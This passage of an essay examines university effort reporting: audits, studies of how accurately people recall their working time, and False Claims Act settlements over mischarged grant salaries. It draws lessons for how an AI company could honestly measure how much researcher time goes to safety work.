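Individual records can also be checked against outside evidence if they are detailed enough. If a report lists teaching separately, an auditor can compare it with the professor's courses in the registrar's records. Riverside included teaching in "all other activities," so auditors couldn't make that comparison. An AI company would make the same mistake if it asked researchers only for the percentage of their time spent on safety. If it also asked for the percentage spent on product work, someone could check whether that figure rose around a launch.

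The auditors also worried about how much payroll certification depended on one person. A project lead at Riverside helped set the budget, could ask for salaries to be moved between grants, and then certified the result. One lead certified an employee's salary on one grant, had it transferred to another grant in the next financial year without giving a reason, and certified the same salary again as reasonable there. A second person with access to the employee's full record could have objected.

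Michigan Tech answered that its project leads knew the work firsthand and could see what percentage of each person's pay came from the project. That is a fair point for a small team with one grant, but a lead who sees that a student was paid 50% from the project doesn't know whether the other 50% came from a second grant that took up most of the student's week. The auditors recommended showing leads each person's full allocation, and Riverside planned to do so by June 2017. Leads could then spot conflicts between projects, but the allocation they saw would still be the payroll plan.

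The universities had the stronger argument on cost. They had to send out and follow up on thousands of forms a year, many of them for people who worked on one project and had nothing to correct. If nearly all of those people signed what the computer had printed, the government was paying for signatures that carried little information. I count this as a reason to improve individual records as much as to abolish them, but universities were under no pressure to improve them.

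OMB had asked for evidence on whether payroll certification worked, but it changed the rule before the audits were finished. It issued the Uniform Guidance in December 2013, and the new rules, which applied to awards from late December 2014, no longer required effort reports. The first of the four audits came out a year after the guidance was issued, and the last came out more than three years after. In COGR's summary of a later panel discussion, Laura Rainey of the NSF inspector general's office acknowledged that the new guidance had overtaken the pilots.

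### How much time the forms took

Universities often supported their case with a survey of over 6,000 researchers, which the Federal Demonstration Partnership reported on in 2007. The researchers spent 42% of their time on federally funded work doing administration before and after the award, leaving 58% for active research. Mosley, Forsberg and Ngo (2020), in *Reducing Administrative Burden in Federal Research Grants to Universities*, cite a 2018 survey that put the administrative share at 44%.

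The surveys asked researchers to estimate how they had divided their time, which is also what an effort report is supposed to contain. So the universities were relying on estimates like these to argue that effort is too hard to measure. Researchers who are fed up with paperwork may also have been more likely to respond. The 42% is reasonable evidence that administration takes a lot of time, but it could easily be off by several points.

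Effort reporting can explain only a small part of the 42% of federal research time spent on administration, which also includes applying for grants, getting safety and ethics approvals, purchasing, hiring and arranging travel. Suppose a professor spends 25 hours a week on federal research for 48 weeks a year. Her administrative work then takes about 500 hours a year. If she signs quarterly effort reports for herself and five others and spends 15 minutes on each, that takes six hours a year, or just over 1% of her administrative time. Even if each report took an hour, it would be less than 5%.

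The later survey also suggests that effort reports were not a major cause of the burden. By 2018, universities had been free to drop them for more than three years, yet the administrative share was slightly higher than in 2007. This is weak evidence, because many universities kept the forms and the government added other requirements in the meantime.

The time needed to ask researchers about their work is therefore a weak objection for an AI company, since six hours a year is about 0.3% of a 2,000-hour working year. A bigger concern is whether the answers contain any information.

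### Asking AI researchers without showing them the plan

An AI company shouldn't show researchers the planned split when it asks how they spent their time. Suppose a company plans for its researchers to spend 25% of their time on safety, but the true average is 15%. It sends out forms with 25% already filled in. If 80% of the researchers leave the number alone and the others correct it to 15%, the reported average is 23%. The company would probably announce, perhaps sincerely, that it had nearly met its target.

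A form with blank boxes for alignment, evaluation, product and other work avoids this. The company can keep the plan in a separate file and compare it with the answers after researchers submit them. If 90 out of 100 researchers report exactly the planned percentage, they are probably copying it, because real weeks are uneven.

Researchers will still know which team they belong to, and someone on the alignment team may assume the expected answer is close to 100%. So the company also has to make sure nobody suffers for giving a different answer. A researcher who was hired for alignment but spent the spring helping with a launch should be able to report 40% without hurting a performance review, a promotion or the team's budget. The simplest way to ensure this is to have someone outside the researcher's management collect the answers and give managers only totals for large groups. Those totals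 shouldn't determine anyone's bonus either, because a manager with money at stake can let the team know which number he or she wants.

Harvard's researchers received forms with a number already printed on them, and certifying a different number could have led to a repayment. An AI company can easily avoid both problems, since it can leave the number off the form and would owe no agency a refund. But without that number, researchers have nothing to prompt them, so their answers will depend on how well they remember what they did.

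## How accurately people recall their own time

In January, a researcher on an AI company's alignment team has to report what percentage of his work from August to December went to alignment, evaluation, product and everything else. He has kept no diary. He first remembers unusual periods, such as two frantic weeks before a launch and the night he finished an alignment paper on deadline. He can't recall most of the ordinary days, so he infers what he did from his team and the plan his manager announced in the summer. His first estimates are 60, 20, 25 and 15 percent, which add up to 120, so he takes ten points each off alignment and product and submits 50, 20, 15 and 15.

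Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011) point out in *The overestimated workweek revisited* that even the simpler task of estimating weekly working hours requires people to decide what counts as work, search their memory for every episode of it and add up the lengths, usually within seconds. When surveys ask people about nearly all their activities one at a time, the answers tend to add up to considerably more than the 168 hours in a week. A form that requires a total of 100% removes the excess, but not necessarily from the activities people overestimated. The researcher cut his figures for alignment and product, but he may have overestimated evaluation instead.

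### Errors that average out and errors that don't

If errors in researchers' estimates are random and independent, the company can learn its average fairly precisely even when individual answers are poor. Suppose it has 300 researchers, and their estimates of their own safety work are typically off by 15 percentage points. A researcher whose true figure is 30% could easily write 15% or 45%, but across the company the high answers mostly cancel the low ones. The typical error of the average is the individual error divided by the square root of the number of people, which here is 15/√300, or about 0.9 points.

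Suppose everyone also overstates the share of their time spent on safety by 5 percentage points, perhaps because management has talked about safety all year. The average would then be 5 points too high. Surveying 3,000 researchers would reduce the random error in the average to about 0.3 points but not the 5-point bias, so the wrong figure would look more precise.

People on the same team can also make the same error. If the 300 researchers work in 30 teams of ten, and everyone on a team takes their answer from the team lead, the company has 30 independent errors instead of 300. The typical error of the average rises to 15/√30, or 2.7 points.

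The accuracy of a company-wide figure depends less on how badly individuals remember than on whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Researchers have compared people's estimates with records of total working hours, the share of work spent on an activity, and the speed of the work. A person can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, someone who thinks she works 60 hours when she works 50 may still know that half of her time went to one project.

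### Total hours

The usual check on estimated hours is a time diary, in which people go through a day activity by activity. Robinson and colleagues used the American Time Use Survey, whose interviewers take respondents through the previous day by telephone, and two Belgian surveys in which 1,796 workers kept a diary for seven days. They concluded that people overestimate their working hours by 5 to 10% relative to their diaries.

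Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, showed that the main table behind the American half of this result couldn't be right, because in one place its averages for men, women and all workers implied that the sample contained a negative percentage of men. When they redid the calculation, people overestimated their "usual" hours by up to 3.7 a week, depending on the survey. But when people reported the hours they had actually worked in the previous week, their average was only 0.2 hours too high, and it was 0.9 hours too low if the diaries came from the same part of the month as the estimates.

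A probable reason is that the survey's interviewers ask about usual hours, then time off, then overtime, before asking for last week's total. An AI company could do the same by asking researchers how they normally divide their time, then about launches, leave and time spent helping other teams, before asking for final percentages.

Robinson and colleagues also found a pattern that they summarized as "the greater the estimate, the greater the overestimate." Frazis and Stewart explain that random error alone can produce this pattern, even if people who work long hours don't exaggerate more than others. If everyone works exactly 45 hours and equal numbers report 40, 45 and 50, the people who report 50 overstate their hours by five and those who report 40 understate theirs by five, but the average is correct.

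An AI company could make the same mistake when checking its safety figures. If it audits only the researchers who reported the most safety work, it will find overstatement even if the errors across the whole company cancel out. It should choose the researchers to audit at random.

*Measuring time at work* (Jacobs, 1998) found that self-reported hours correlated well with another measure of work time. This suggests that self-reports can show who works more than whom, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. If everyone added exactly five hours to their true total, reported and true hours would still correlate perfectly.

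An error in total hours distorts the share of time spent on safety only if it affects some activities proportionally more than others. A researcher who spent 15 of 60 hours on safety but overstates both numbers by a tenth will still report the correct share of 25%.

### Shares of the work

The closest thing to a test of effort reporting is a study of software testing, which means writing and running code to check whether other code does what it should. In *Developer Testing in the IDE*, Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019) monitored 2,443 software engineers over two and a half years through plugins in the programs they used to write and run code. One plugin, WatchDog, recorded when a developer was reading or typing and whether the file was test code or production code, the code that does the program's job. It stopped counting when the developer was inactive.

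When developers registered a project with WatchDog, an optional survey asked how much of their time they spent on testing. Some of the 2,443 developers used a different plugin without this survey, so the comparison covers fewer people. The average estimate was 49.5%, but the logs recorded 28%. Random errors would have mostly canceled out in a group this large, so a gap of more than 20 points means either that many developers were wrong in the same direction or that the estimates and the logs measured different things.

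Both are probably true. The developers gave their estimates at registration, before the plugin started recording, so they were stating a general belief or making a forecast rather than recalling the recorded period. Their median answer was exactly 50%, which matches a famous rule of thumb from Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, that half of development time goes to testing. Some developers may have repeated that rule, much as the 1966 Harvard form encouraged researchers to repeat the budget.

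The log also classified work by file rather than by purpose. A developer who opens production code to find out why a test failed would probably call that testing, but WatchDog counted it as production work. Beller and colleagues found that developers reacted to a failed test this way about a fifth of the time. The plugin also missed manual tests and tests run on other machines. Beller and colleagues assumed that the ratio of testing to other work was the same outside the editor as inside it, but had no data on this.

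*How (Much) Do Developers Test?*, an earlier study by Beller, Gousios and Zaidman, followed 40 students through a ten-week software course. The students estimated that they spent 27% of their time on tests, but the logs showed 9%. The course required them to deliver well-tested software, so they had good reason to think of themselves as people who test a lot.

The students' highest and lowest estimates were fairly close to the highest and lowest logged figures, but the students with the highest estimates weren't necessarily the ones who tested the most. The similarity therefore doesn't support Beller and colleagues' suggestion that students who tested very little or a great deal at least knew they were unusual.

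Debugging, or finding and fixing faults in code, shows a similar gap. According to *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (2021), developers say they spend between 20% and 60% of their working time on it, while logs show them using the debugger for 14% of their active time in the editor. Developers also debug without the debugger, by reading code or adding print statements, and the 14% figure excludes that time. This difference in definition may explain much of the gap.

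The official figure for how professors spend their time can also differ from a more detailed record. Ziker's *The Long, Lonely Job of Homo Academicus* describes a study of 30 professors at Boise State University. Every other day for two weeks, student assistants asked them to list everything they had done in the previous 24 hours. The 166 days of records showed an average week of 61 hours, with about 40% spent on teaching, compared with the 60% that university policy set as the standard workload.

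This shows how wrong a professor's answer could be if it were inferred from the job description, but it doesn't test memory, because Ziker didn't ask the professors to estimate their shares beforehand. Teaching took about 24.5 hours, or about 60% of a 40-hour week, so the policy figure would have looked right to anyone who forgot the 21 hours worked beyond 40. The professors were volunteers at one university, and April may not be typical of the year, so the 40% shouldn't be applied to professors in general.

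The professors also spent 13% of their weekdays on email and 17% in meetings, for a mix of teaching, research and committee work. Five months later, hardly any of them could say how much of that time had gone to each.

### Speed

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found an even larger mistake when it asked programmers whether AI had saved them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who knew their projects very well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Afterward, the developers said that AI had reduced their working time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%.

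Experts made the same mistake. Before the results were known, 34 economists forecast average savings of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists forecast 38%. Averaging the forecasts didn't help because nearly all of them erred in the same direction.

Still, these developers had a decent idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took. METR's own measurements also relied on developers reporting how long they had worked on each task after finishing it, and screen recordings provided a check on many of these reports. The developers could apparently report roughly how long a task had just taken, even though they were wrong about how AI had affected their speed.

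The trial is weaker evidence about effort than the testing studies, because judging whether AI made you faster requires imagining how long the same task would have taken without it. Reporting how much of your autumn went to safety only requires remembering what happened. The trial's main lesson for effort reporting is that a group of competent people can share a large error about their own work without noticing.

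The slowdown itself is out of date. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The uncertainty was large, with ranges from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, perhaps by much more than these estimates, because some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing from the experiment.

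*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the follow-up, found that AI cut the time by 6% overall but by 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial saving. So their predictions were somewhat informative about where AI would help.

People have meanwhile begun to report much larger gains from AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, and METR suspects this is because they remember the earlier trial. If so, people may become more careful once they have seen how wrong such estimates can be. But METR's staff may also do work that benefits less from AI.

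### What makes the error larger

Asking people about their time sooner may not make their answers more accurate. In the best direct comparison, a US survey described by Robinson and colleagues, people estimated their time on nine household tasks, such as cooking and laundry, and also completed a diary. Men estimated 23 hours of housework a week, against 10 in the diary, and women estimated 32 hours against 17. The gap didn't shrink when the question covered only the previous day, even though the diary covered that same day.

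A five-month delay must make recall somewhat less accurate, because people forget which weeks they spent helping another team. The housework results suggest that a shorter delay won't necessarily remove a bias that people share. Asking people to reconstruct the day in order seems to help, because they can then assign each hour to only one main activity.

Asking about more specific activities doesn't reliably make recall accurate either. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002) reports that people overestimated paid work by 10 to 15% but housework by up to 50%, even when asked about specific chores. One reason may be that chores overlap. Someone who cooks while the washing machine runs can count the same hour as both cooking and laundry.

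AI researchers increasingly have AI agents working on several tasks at once, as many developers now do, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A researcher who spends three hours supervising two agents, one on an alignment experiment and the other on product code, may remember spending three hours on each.

The number of boxes on the form could also affect the answers. None of these studies tested this for effort reports, but researchers who only vaguely remember how they spent their time might give answers closer to an even split. Suppose the true safety share is 15%, and answers move a fifth of the way toward an even split among the boxes. If the form has four boxes and one of them is "safety", the reported share is 17%. If two of the four are "alignment" and "evaluation" and the company counts both as safety, the reported share is 22%. A company that adds a second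 safety box could report more safety work even if its staff did no more of it. It should keep the same boxes from year to year, or test a new form on half its staff before switching.

People also overstate activities that make them look good. Robinson and colleagues report that Americans estimated they spent two hours a week volunteering and 1.5 hours at religious services, when diaries showed about one hour for each. They underestimated sleep and free time. Robinson and colleagues also cite a study in which almost half of the members of swimming and tennis clubs claimed more than twice as many visits as the clubs' sign-in records showed, and those records didn't depend on anyone's memory.

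### Would researchers overstate safety?

Safety work, like volunteering, is something people may like to think they do. Many people in AI think safety is important and somewhat neglected, and some took their jobs because of it. A researcher who spent most of the autumn making a coding assistant faster may prefer to remember the weeks he spent testing whether it could be misused. He could overstate his safety time without lying, by counting the hours he is unsure about as safety work.

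Testing looks like a good comparison because developers also regard it as something they ought to do, but they don't necessarily enjoy it. *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (2023) found that many wanted to do less of it because they thought it was boring. Beller and colleagues suggest that this tedium could explain part of the overestimate. They also cite research in which people overestimated small tasks and underestimated large ones. The debugging figures also suggest a cause other than wanting to look good, because few developers would boast about how long they spend fixing faults.

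These explanations imply different errors in estimates of safety time at AI companies. If people overstate the time they spend on admirable work, the safety estimates will be too high nearly everywhere. If they overstate tedious work, researchers who love alignment work might underestimate how much of it they do. If they overstate small activities, the safety estimates will be too high on product teams, but a team that works almost entirely on safety might overstate its product work instead.

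Some employees may also want the safety figure to be low. A researcher who thinks the company neglects safety could report the hours he is unsure about as non-safety work to make the point. This would partly offset the upward bias at a company with many internal critics.

Researchers seem more likely to overstate their safety time than to understate it. Most safety work happens alongside larger amounts of other research, and a company's public commitments encourage everyone to report the higher figure. Tests that serve both a safety study and a launch add to the overstatement, because a researcher can honestly remember them as either.

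But no one should use the testing studies to calculate a correction. The professional developers overstated testing by a factor of about 1.8 and the students by a factor of three. If a company reported 25% for safety, these factors would reduce it to 14% or 8%, but if its researchers had estimated accurately, the true figure would be 25%. That range is too wide to determine whether the company had met a target.

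### When an estimate is good enough

Memory may be adequate for people whose work barely varies, such as a doctoral student with a single grant. At an AI company, a researcher who studies models' inner workings and never helps with launches could report spending 100% of their time on safety and be off by only a few percentage points.

Time is harder to report accurately for people who move between safety and product work. Suppose 50 of the 300 researchers do only alignment, 100 do only product work, and the other 150 spend 20% of their time on safety. The true average is 26.7%. If the 150 overstate their safety work by ten percentage points each and everyone else is accurate, the company will report 31.7%. The whole 5-point error comes from half of the researchers, so the company can concentrate its checks on them.

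Estimates may also be good enough for comparisons if their bias is consistent. If everyone always overstated their safety time by five percentage points, a reported rise from 20% to 25% would still reflect a real rise of five points. But shared biases can change. Robinson and colleagues cite studies in which the gap between Americans' estimated and recorded working hours grew from 1.3 hours a week in 1965 to 6.2 in 1985, then fell to 2.7 in the mid-1990s. If a company announces a safety target between two surveys, that could change how its researchers recall the second year.

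The company could measure this bias by choosing 60 of the 150 mixed researchers at random and having them record their time during the work or within about a day. At the end of the period, they would fill in the ordinary form without looking at the record. If individual errors are still about 15 points, the average difference between form and record would be accurate to within about four points. Because only half of the company's researchers are in the mixed group, the company could then estimate the error in the company-wide average to within about two points.

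The test would probably make recall at the company look slightly more accurate than it is, because people who have written down what they did every day for months are likely to remember it better than their colleagues, even without consulting the record. The company could reduce this effect by having each person keep the record for only a few randomly chosen weeks, but it would then need more people to get the same precision.

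## What went wrong in the cases that universities settled

A professor who honestly misremembers how she spent her time hasn't broken the False Claims Act, even if the university bills a grant for the wrong percentage. The Act applies only to people who submit false claims "knowingly", but that includes people who deliberately avoid finding out whether a claim is true or recklessly disregard whether it is, as well as those who know it is false. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to cheat. An administrator who has heard for years that nobody fills in the forms honestly, and who keeps sending the bills, could be liable.

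A university that loses in court pays three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. The government can also bar it from further contracts (Zelenay and Ochsenbein, 2023, *Inside Higher Education's New FCA Liability Challenges*). If the cancer professor's false 25% cost the government $18,000 for the year, triple damages come to $54,000. In 2008 the penalty was $5,500 to $11,000 per claim, so twelve monthly bills could have added $66,000 to $132,000.

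A university can owe far more if the false figure was already in the grant application. Adams and Frisina (2019) explain in *Duke Deal Signals FCA Dangers Faced By Federal Grantees* that three federal appeals courts have treated the whole grant as the government's loss in such cases, because the agency could have given the money to somebody else. In one case, over a training grant at Cornell's medical college, the jury's award was three years of funding, $285,238, tripled. The appeals court refused to subtract anything for the research the college had done.

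Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In four of the cases below, the whistleblowers received between 16.5% and 19% of the settlement. If a whistleblower pursues a suit that the government has declined to join, the share is between 25% and 30%.

In all of the cases below, the university paid to settle, the government dropped its claims, and no court decided whether the university had broken the law. A university can have good reasons to settle even when it expects to win. If it had a 40% chance of losing the professor's case, its expected damages alone would be $21,600, more than the $18,000 it could pay back to settle. The government's press releases can obscure the lack of a ruling. *Rice University pays to resolve claims it defrauded federal grant program* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020) states that Rice "knowingly" mischarged its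 grants, and a few paragraphs later that the settlement involved no determination of liability. Columbia University and Hunter College admitted specific facts when they settled, so their cases are better evidence of what went wrong than the others.

### Other work charged to the grant

The Scripps Research Institute, a biomedical research center, paid $10 million in 2020 to settle claims that it had charged NIH projects for time its faculty spent writing new grant applications, teaching and sitting on committees. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Scripps Research Institute To Pay $10 Million*, this happened because Scripps had no system between 2008 and 2016 for properly separating that time from work on the projects. Writing applications is a legitimate expense, but the government said Scripps should have treated it as overhead.

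Thomas Burris, a former Scripps employee, brought the case and received $1.75 million. According to PubKGroup's *Scripps Pays $10M for Alleged FCA Violations*, he said Scripps required its investigators to cover their entire salaries from federal grants. Under such a rule, an investigator who spent a tenth of the week on teaching and grant applications could honestly charge only 90% of their salary to grants, and nobody would pay the rest. Scripps called the matter an accounting discrepancy. But if it did have that rule, almost any honest report would have left a researcher underpaid, so false reports were to be expected.

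Yale's researchers had a similar problem every summer, when Yale didn't pay their academic-year salary and their only income was whatever they charged to grants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Yale University to Pay $7.6 Million* (2008) describes the allegation that some of them charged 100% of their summer effort to federal grants while doing significant unrelated work. Half of the $7.6 million was damages and half was penalties. The settlement also covered a separate allegation that researchers had moved unrelated costs onto expiring grants to avoid returning unspent money.

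The government alleged that from November 2006 to September 2018, Rice University budgeted for graduate students' stipends in its grant proposals and then used part of the money to pay the students for unrelated teaching. Rice paid $3,754,186, which was double the government's loss, so the loss was about $1.9 million over almost twelve years.

Hunter College in New York used a spreadsheet to show how staff at its center for HIV studies divided their time. It listed them as working entirely on NIH research, although they also did projects for outside clients, who paid the college for the work. The college therefore collected twice for some of the same hours. Both Hunter and Jeffrey Parsons-Hietikko, the professor who approved the spreadsheet, admitted that it was wrong, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Civil Fraud Lawsuit*. Together they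 paid $575,000 in 2023 to settle the case, which also covered bonuses and the professor's scuba-diving trips. A postdoctoral researcher had reported them, according to Mark A. Strauss Law's *Public College and Former Professor Pay $575K to Settle Whistleblower Lawsuit*.

At an AI company, the equivalent of grant writing and committee work would be general work such as hiring interviews, company meetings and performance reviews. Suppose 20% of research time goes to safety, 60% to product and 20% to general work. If the form has no box for general work, researchers have to record it as safety or product. Dividing it in proportion to the time spent on each raises the reported safety share to 25%, and counting it all as safety raises the share to 40%. With a separate box, the safety share stays at 20% and outsiders can see how much time went to general work.

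A company could also easily repeat the problem with Hunter's spreadsheet by continuing to list alignment researchers as 100% safety in its staffing plan while they worked on a launch. Correcting the plan would make the company look worse, and nobody outside the company would know the plan was wrong.

### Time divided by formula

At Harvard's public health school, Professor Donna Spiegelman and her team did statistical analysis for other researchers' long-running health studies, which were funded by many separate NIH grants on subjects from restless legs to mercury and heart disease. The government alleged that the team divided its time evenly across the grants it supported, without accurately accounting for the time each one took. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Harvard University Agrees to Pay Over $1.3 Million to Resolve Allegations* also describes a claim that Spiegelman overstated her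 time on an AIDS grant.

Suppose a statistician works 25 hours in a week on one grant and 5 hours on each of three others. If the university splits the time evenly, it charges 10 hours to each grant. The three smaller grants then pay for twice the work they received, and the first pays for only 10 of its 25 hours. The total is still 40 hours, so applying the 100% rule wouldn't reveal the error.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Harvard shows how slowly the university dealt with mischarged salaries. In about 2011, Harvard apparently told Spiegelman to charge only for direct work on each grant, but it did too little to check that the team had complied. Harvard began an internal review in 2015 and reported the problem to the government in May 2016. It examined 12 grants from 2009 to 2014 and extrapolated the errors to similar grants, which gave a total of $1,359,791.76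 in mischarged salaries. In 2020, Harvard repaid that sum plus interest, with no multiplier.

The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health admitted no liability. It said its investigation had found charges that "could not be fully documented", and The Harvard Crimson reported that both Harvard and Spiegelman denied overcharging on purpose. The denials may well be true, since the government alleged only that the school knew or should have known about the overcharges, and a formula can produce overcharges without anyone intending them.

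An AI company would be tempted to use a formula for teams that serve everyone, such as the engineers who keep its computing clusters running. If they support three product groups and one safety group, the company could book a quarter of their time to safety, even if the safety group needed only a tenth of it. The formula would also give 25% every year, regardless of what the engineers did. A company could still use a formula for small shared teams if it published the formula and the number of people it covered, and occasionally checked the result against a record of the requests the engineers had handled.

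### Reports signed late or without knowledge

At Columbia University's AIDS program, finance staff supplied the percentages on the effort reports of nearly 200 New York employees, with little or no knowledge of which grants those employees worked on. The leads of the grants then certified large batches of reports without asking whether the figures were right. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Settles Civil Fraud Claims Against Columbia University* gives examples from the government's complaint. One finance analyst said he had spent 15 to 20% of his time on the program's largest grant in fiscal 2010, but his report showed 85%. A subcontracts manager worked on four grants, but her report showed 100% of her effort on one.

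Columbia paid $9,020,073 in 2014. It admitted that it had not used a suitable way to verify the charges, that some reports were inaccurate, and that it had billed certain grants for other work. The case began with a 2011 complaint from the program's former finance director, according to The Scientist's *Columbia Pays Millions to Settle Fraud Claim*.

This is a much worse problem than faulty memory, because neither the person who supplied the percentage on each report nor the person who signed it had to know anything about the employee's week. An AI company would have the same problem if its operations staff filled in researchers' percentages from the organization chart and a research director approved 200 of them in an afternoon.

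The University of North Texas Health Science Center paid $13,073,000 in 2018, well above Columbia's sum, for what looks like a less serious failure. It had told the government that between January 2011 and February 2016 it did not make sure people certified their effort reports accurately and on time. U.S. Department of Justice's *University of North Texas Health Science Center to Pay $13 Million* (2018) adds that some salary payments didn't match the reports. The government did not say how much of the reported work was not done, and some of the $13 million may have repaid salaries for real work that the university could no longer prove. The law firm Jones Day thought the sum might have been larger if a whistleblower had started the case.

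After overhauling its system, the University of North Texas Health Science Center reviewed 120 projects from summer 2017 and reported that staff had certified 97 of them within four weeks and the other 23 within six. Those times are good, but they aren't evidence that the certifications were accurate.

For an AI company that publishes an annual safety share, the risk of late records would be greatest in the weeks before publication. If a third of its researchers hadn't answered by then, a manager could fill the gaps with planned percentages, and readers of the published figure couldn't tell. The company could guard against this by publishing the response rate and keeping late answers separate from on-time ones.

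The University of Florida paid the most, $19.875 million in 2015. The government alleged that from 2005 to 2010 the university charged grants for employees' salaries without documents to support the level of effort it claimed. The disputed charges involved hundreds of grants, worth about $1 billion in total according to WilmerHale's *False Claims Act Lawsuits Increasingly Target Universities* (2016).

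Only part of the $19.875 million settlement concerned effort reporting. The U.S. Department of Justice's *University of Florida Agrees to Pay $19.875 Million* lists two other allegations, that Florida charged grants directly for administrative equipment and supplies and that it inflated the cost of services from an affiliated company in Jacksonville. The department did not divide the sum among the three allegations, so the total can't be treated as the cost of false effort reports alone. The university wrote in *Federal Settlement Comes Long After UF Overhauls Its Research Accounting System* (2015) that it had set aside much of the money years earlier, expecting a settlement after the audit findings.

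In the newest case, the University of Missouri agreed in July 2026 to pay $121,600.50 after reporting that two former employees of an imaging center, one of them a project lead, had submitted improper claims to an NIH grant. HHS OIG's *University of Missouri* (2026) alleges that these included claims for "time not expended", services that nobody had performed, and items the grant didn't allow. Missouri settled under the Civil Monetary Penalties Law, which lets the HHS inspector general impose sanctions over HHS grants, as Report on Research Compliance (2021) explains in connection with undocumented salary charges at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. A search limited to False Claims Act settlements would miss both cases.

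### More time than the researcher had

Some universities promised effort that their researchers couldn't have given. Northwestern paid $5.5 million in 2003 to settle claims that its grant applications had overstated how much of their effort its medical researchers could devote to the work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Northwestern University Will Pay $5.5 Million* (2003) also describes an allegation that the university knowingly failed to provide the share of effort that agencies required. Richard Schwiderski, who had worked in the university's research administration office, brought the suit and received $907,500.

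Part of the problem at Northwestern was how to count researchers' total working time. Some of its medical researchers had a second salary from a medical practice legally separate from the university. Brainard (2004), in *Accounting for Researchers' Time*, reported that the university was accused of billing grants for time its researchers had spent treating patients. Johns Hopkins, which paid $2.6 million in 2004, also had doctors on a separate payroll. A whistleblower there said that an addiction researcher had billed more than 100% of his available time. A lawyer for universities told Brainard that NIH's own policies discouraged them from tracking salaries from several sources. That is a fair defense of the administrators, but it doesn't make the percentages accurate.

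At Weill Cornell, the medical college in the training-grant case that went to a jury, a project lead allegedly left active projects out of her grant applications. Counting those projects, she had promised more than 100% of her time. The college paid $2,606,751, and a judge approved the settlement in 2009 over the objections of the whistleblower who started the case, according to LawFuel's *Weill Medical College of Cornell University To Pay $2.6 Million*, a copy of the prosecutors' announcement.

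Harvard and an affiliated hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, paid over $3.25 million in 2002 and 2004 for failures on four grants for research on aging. They had reported the problems themselves. The government said Harvard had improperly billed $1.9 million of the $5.5 million it charged. LawFuel (2004) lists salaries for physician-scientists who didn't work on the main grant, and for one who fell short of its 75% effort requirement. The list also includes researchers who didn't meet a citizenship rule, laboratory animals and supplies.

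Andrew Balas, the former dean of Saint Louis University's public health school, alleged in 2005 that some faculty members had inflated their supplemental income by exaggerating their time on grants from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The university settled for $1 million in 2008, and Balas received $190,000 of it. The university told Insurance Journal that the researchers had completed all the work and that the dispute was about how to calculate payment for extra time. The two accounts are close, because someone has to decide when a full-time professor's extra work begins, and the faculty members reporting the hours were paid more if more of their work counted as extra.

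The case that the Research Foundation of the State University of New York settled for $313,574 in 2024 has little to do with effort reporting, though it sometimes appears in lists of effort cases. A scientist at Albany allegedly hadn't told NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration about a job at Wuhan University and funding from China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Research Foundation Pays $313,574 To Resolve Claims* mentions effort reporting only in a remark by a Commerce Department investigator. The case does share one problem with Weill Cornell's, which is that an agency can't judge whether a scientist has time for its project if it doesn't know about the scientist's other projects.

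AI companies could overcommit people just as easily. A company might announce that 100 researchers will spend half their time on safety, while its product schedules assume 70% of the same people's time. The two plans add up to 120%, and the safety work will probably fall short because no customers are waiting for it. Comparing the plans before the announcement would reveal the conflict in minutes. The comparison would have to include contractors and people on loan from a parent company, or the company would repeat Northwestern's mistake with the doctors.

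### Who noticed

Of the 16 cases in the table, eight began with whistleblowers, four with the institution's own disclosure, and one with an audit. The government did not announce what prompted the other three.

| Institution and year of settlement | Payment | Alleged failure in reporting time | Other matters in the settlement | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, 2003 | $5.5 million | Overstated committed effort | Not specified | Former research office employee |
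| Johns Hopkins, 2004 | $2.6 million | More than 100% of a researcher's time | Promised work by others never done | Whistleblower |
| Harvard and Beth Israel, 2002 and 2004 | $3.25 million | Salaries for people not on the grant | Supplies, animals, ineligible staff | Self-disclosed |
| Saint Louis, 2008 | $1 million | Overstated time for extra pay | None | Former dean |
| Yale, 2008 | $7.6 million | Unrelated summer work | Costs moved between grants | Not announced |
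| Weill Cornell, 2009 | $2.6 million | Commitments above 100% | None | Whistleblower |
| Columbia, 2014 | $9.0 million | Certification without knowledge | None | Former finance director |
| Florida, 2015 | $19.9 million | Undocumented effort | Supplies, affiliate's charges | Audit |
| North Texas, 2018 | $13.1 million | Late and inaccurate certification | None | Self-disclosed |
| Texas A&M Research Foundation, 2018 | $750,000 | Salaries for people not on the grants | Travel, supplies, ineligible pay | Two compliance employees |
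| Harvard, 2020 | $1.4 million | Time divided evenly | None | Self-disclosed |
| Rice, 2020 | $3.8 million | Unrelated teaching | None | Not announced |
| Scripps, 2020 | $10 million | Grant writing, teaching, committees | None | Former employee |
| Hunter, 2023 | $575,000 | Work for private clients | Travel, bonuses | Postdoctoral researcher |
| SUNY Research Foundation, 2024 | $314,000 | None directly | Undisclosed foreign support | Not announced |
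| Missouri, 2026 | $122,000 | Time not worked | Services and items | Self-disclosed |

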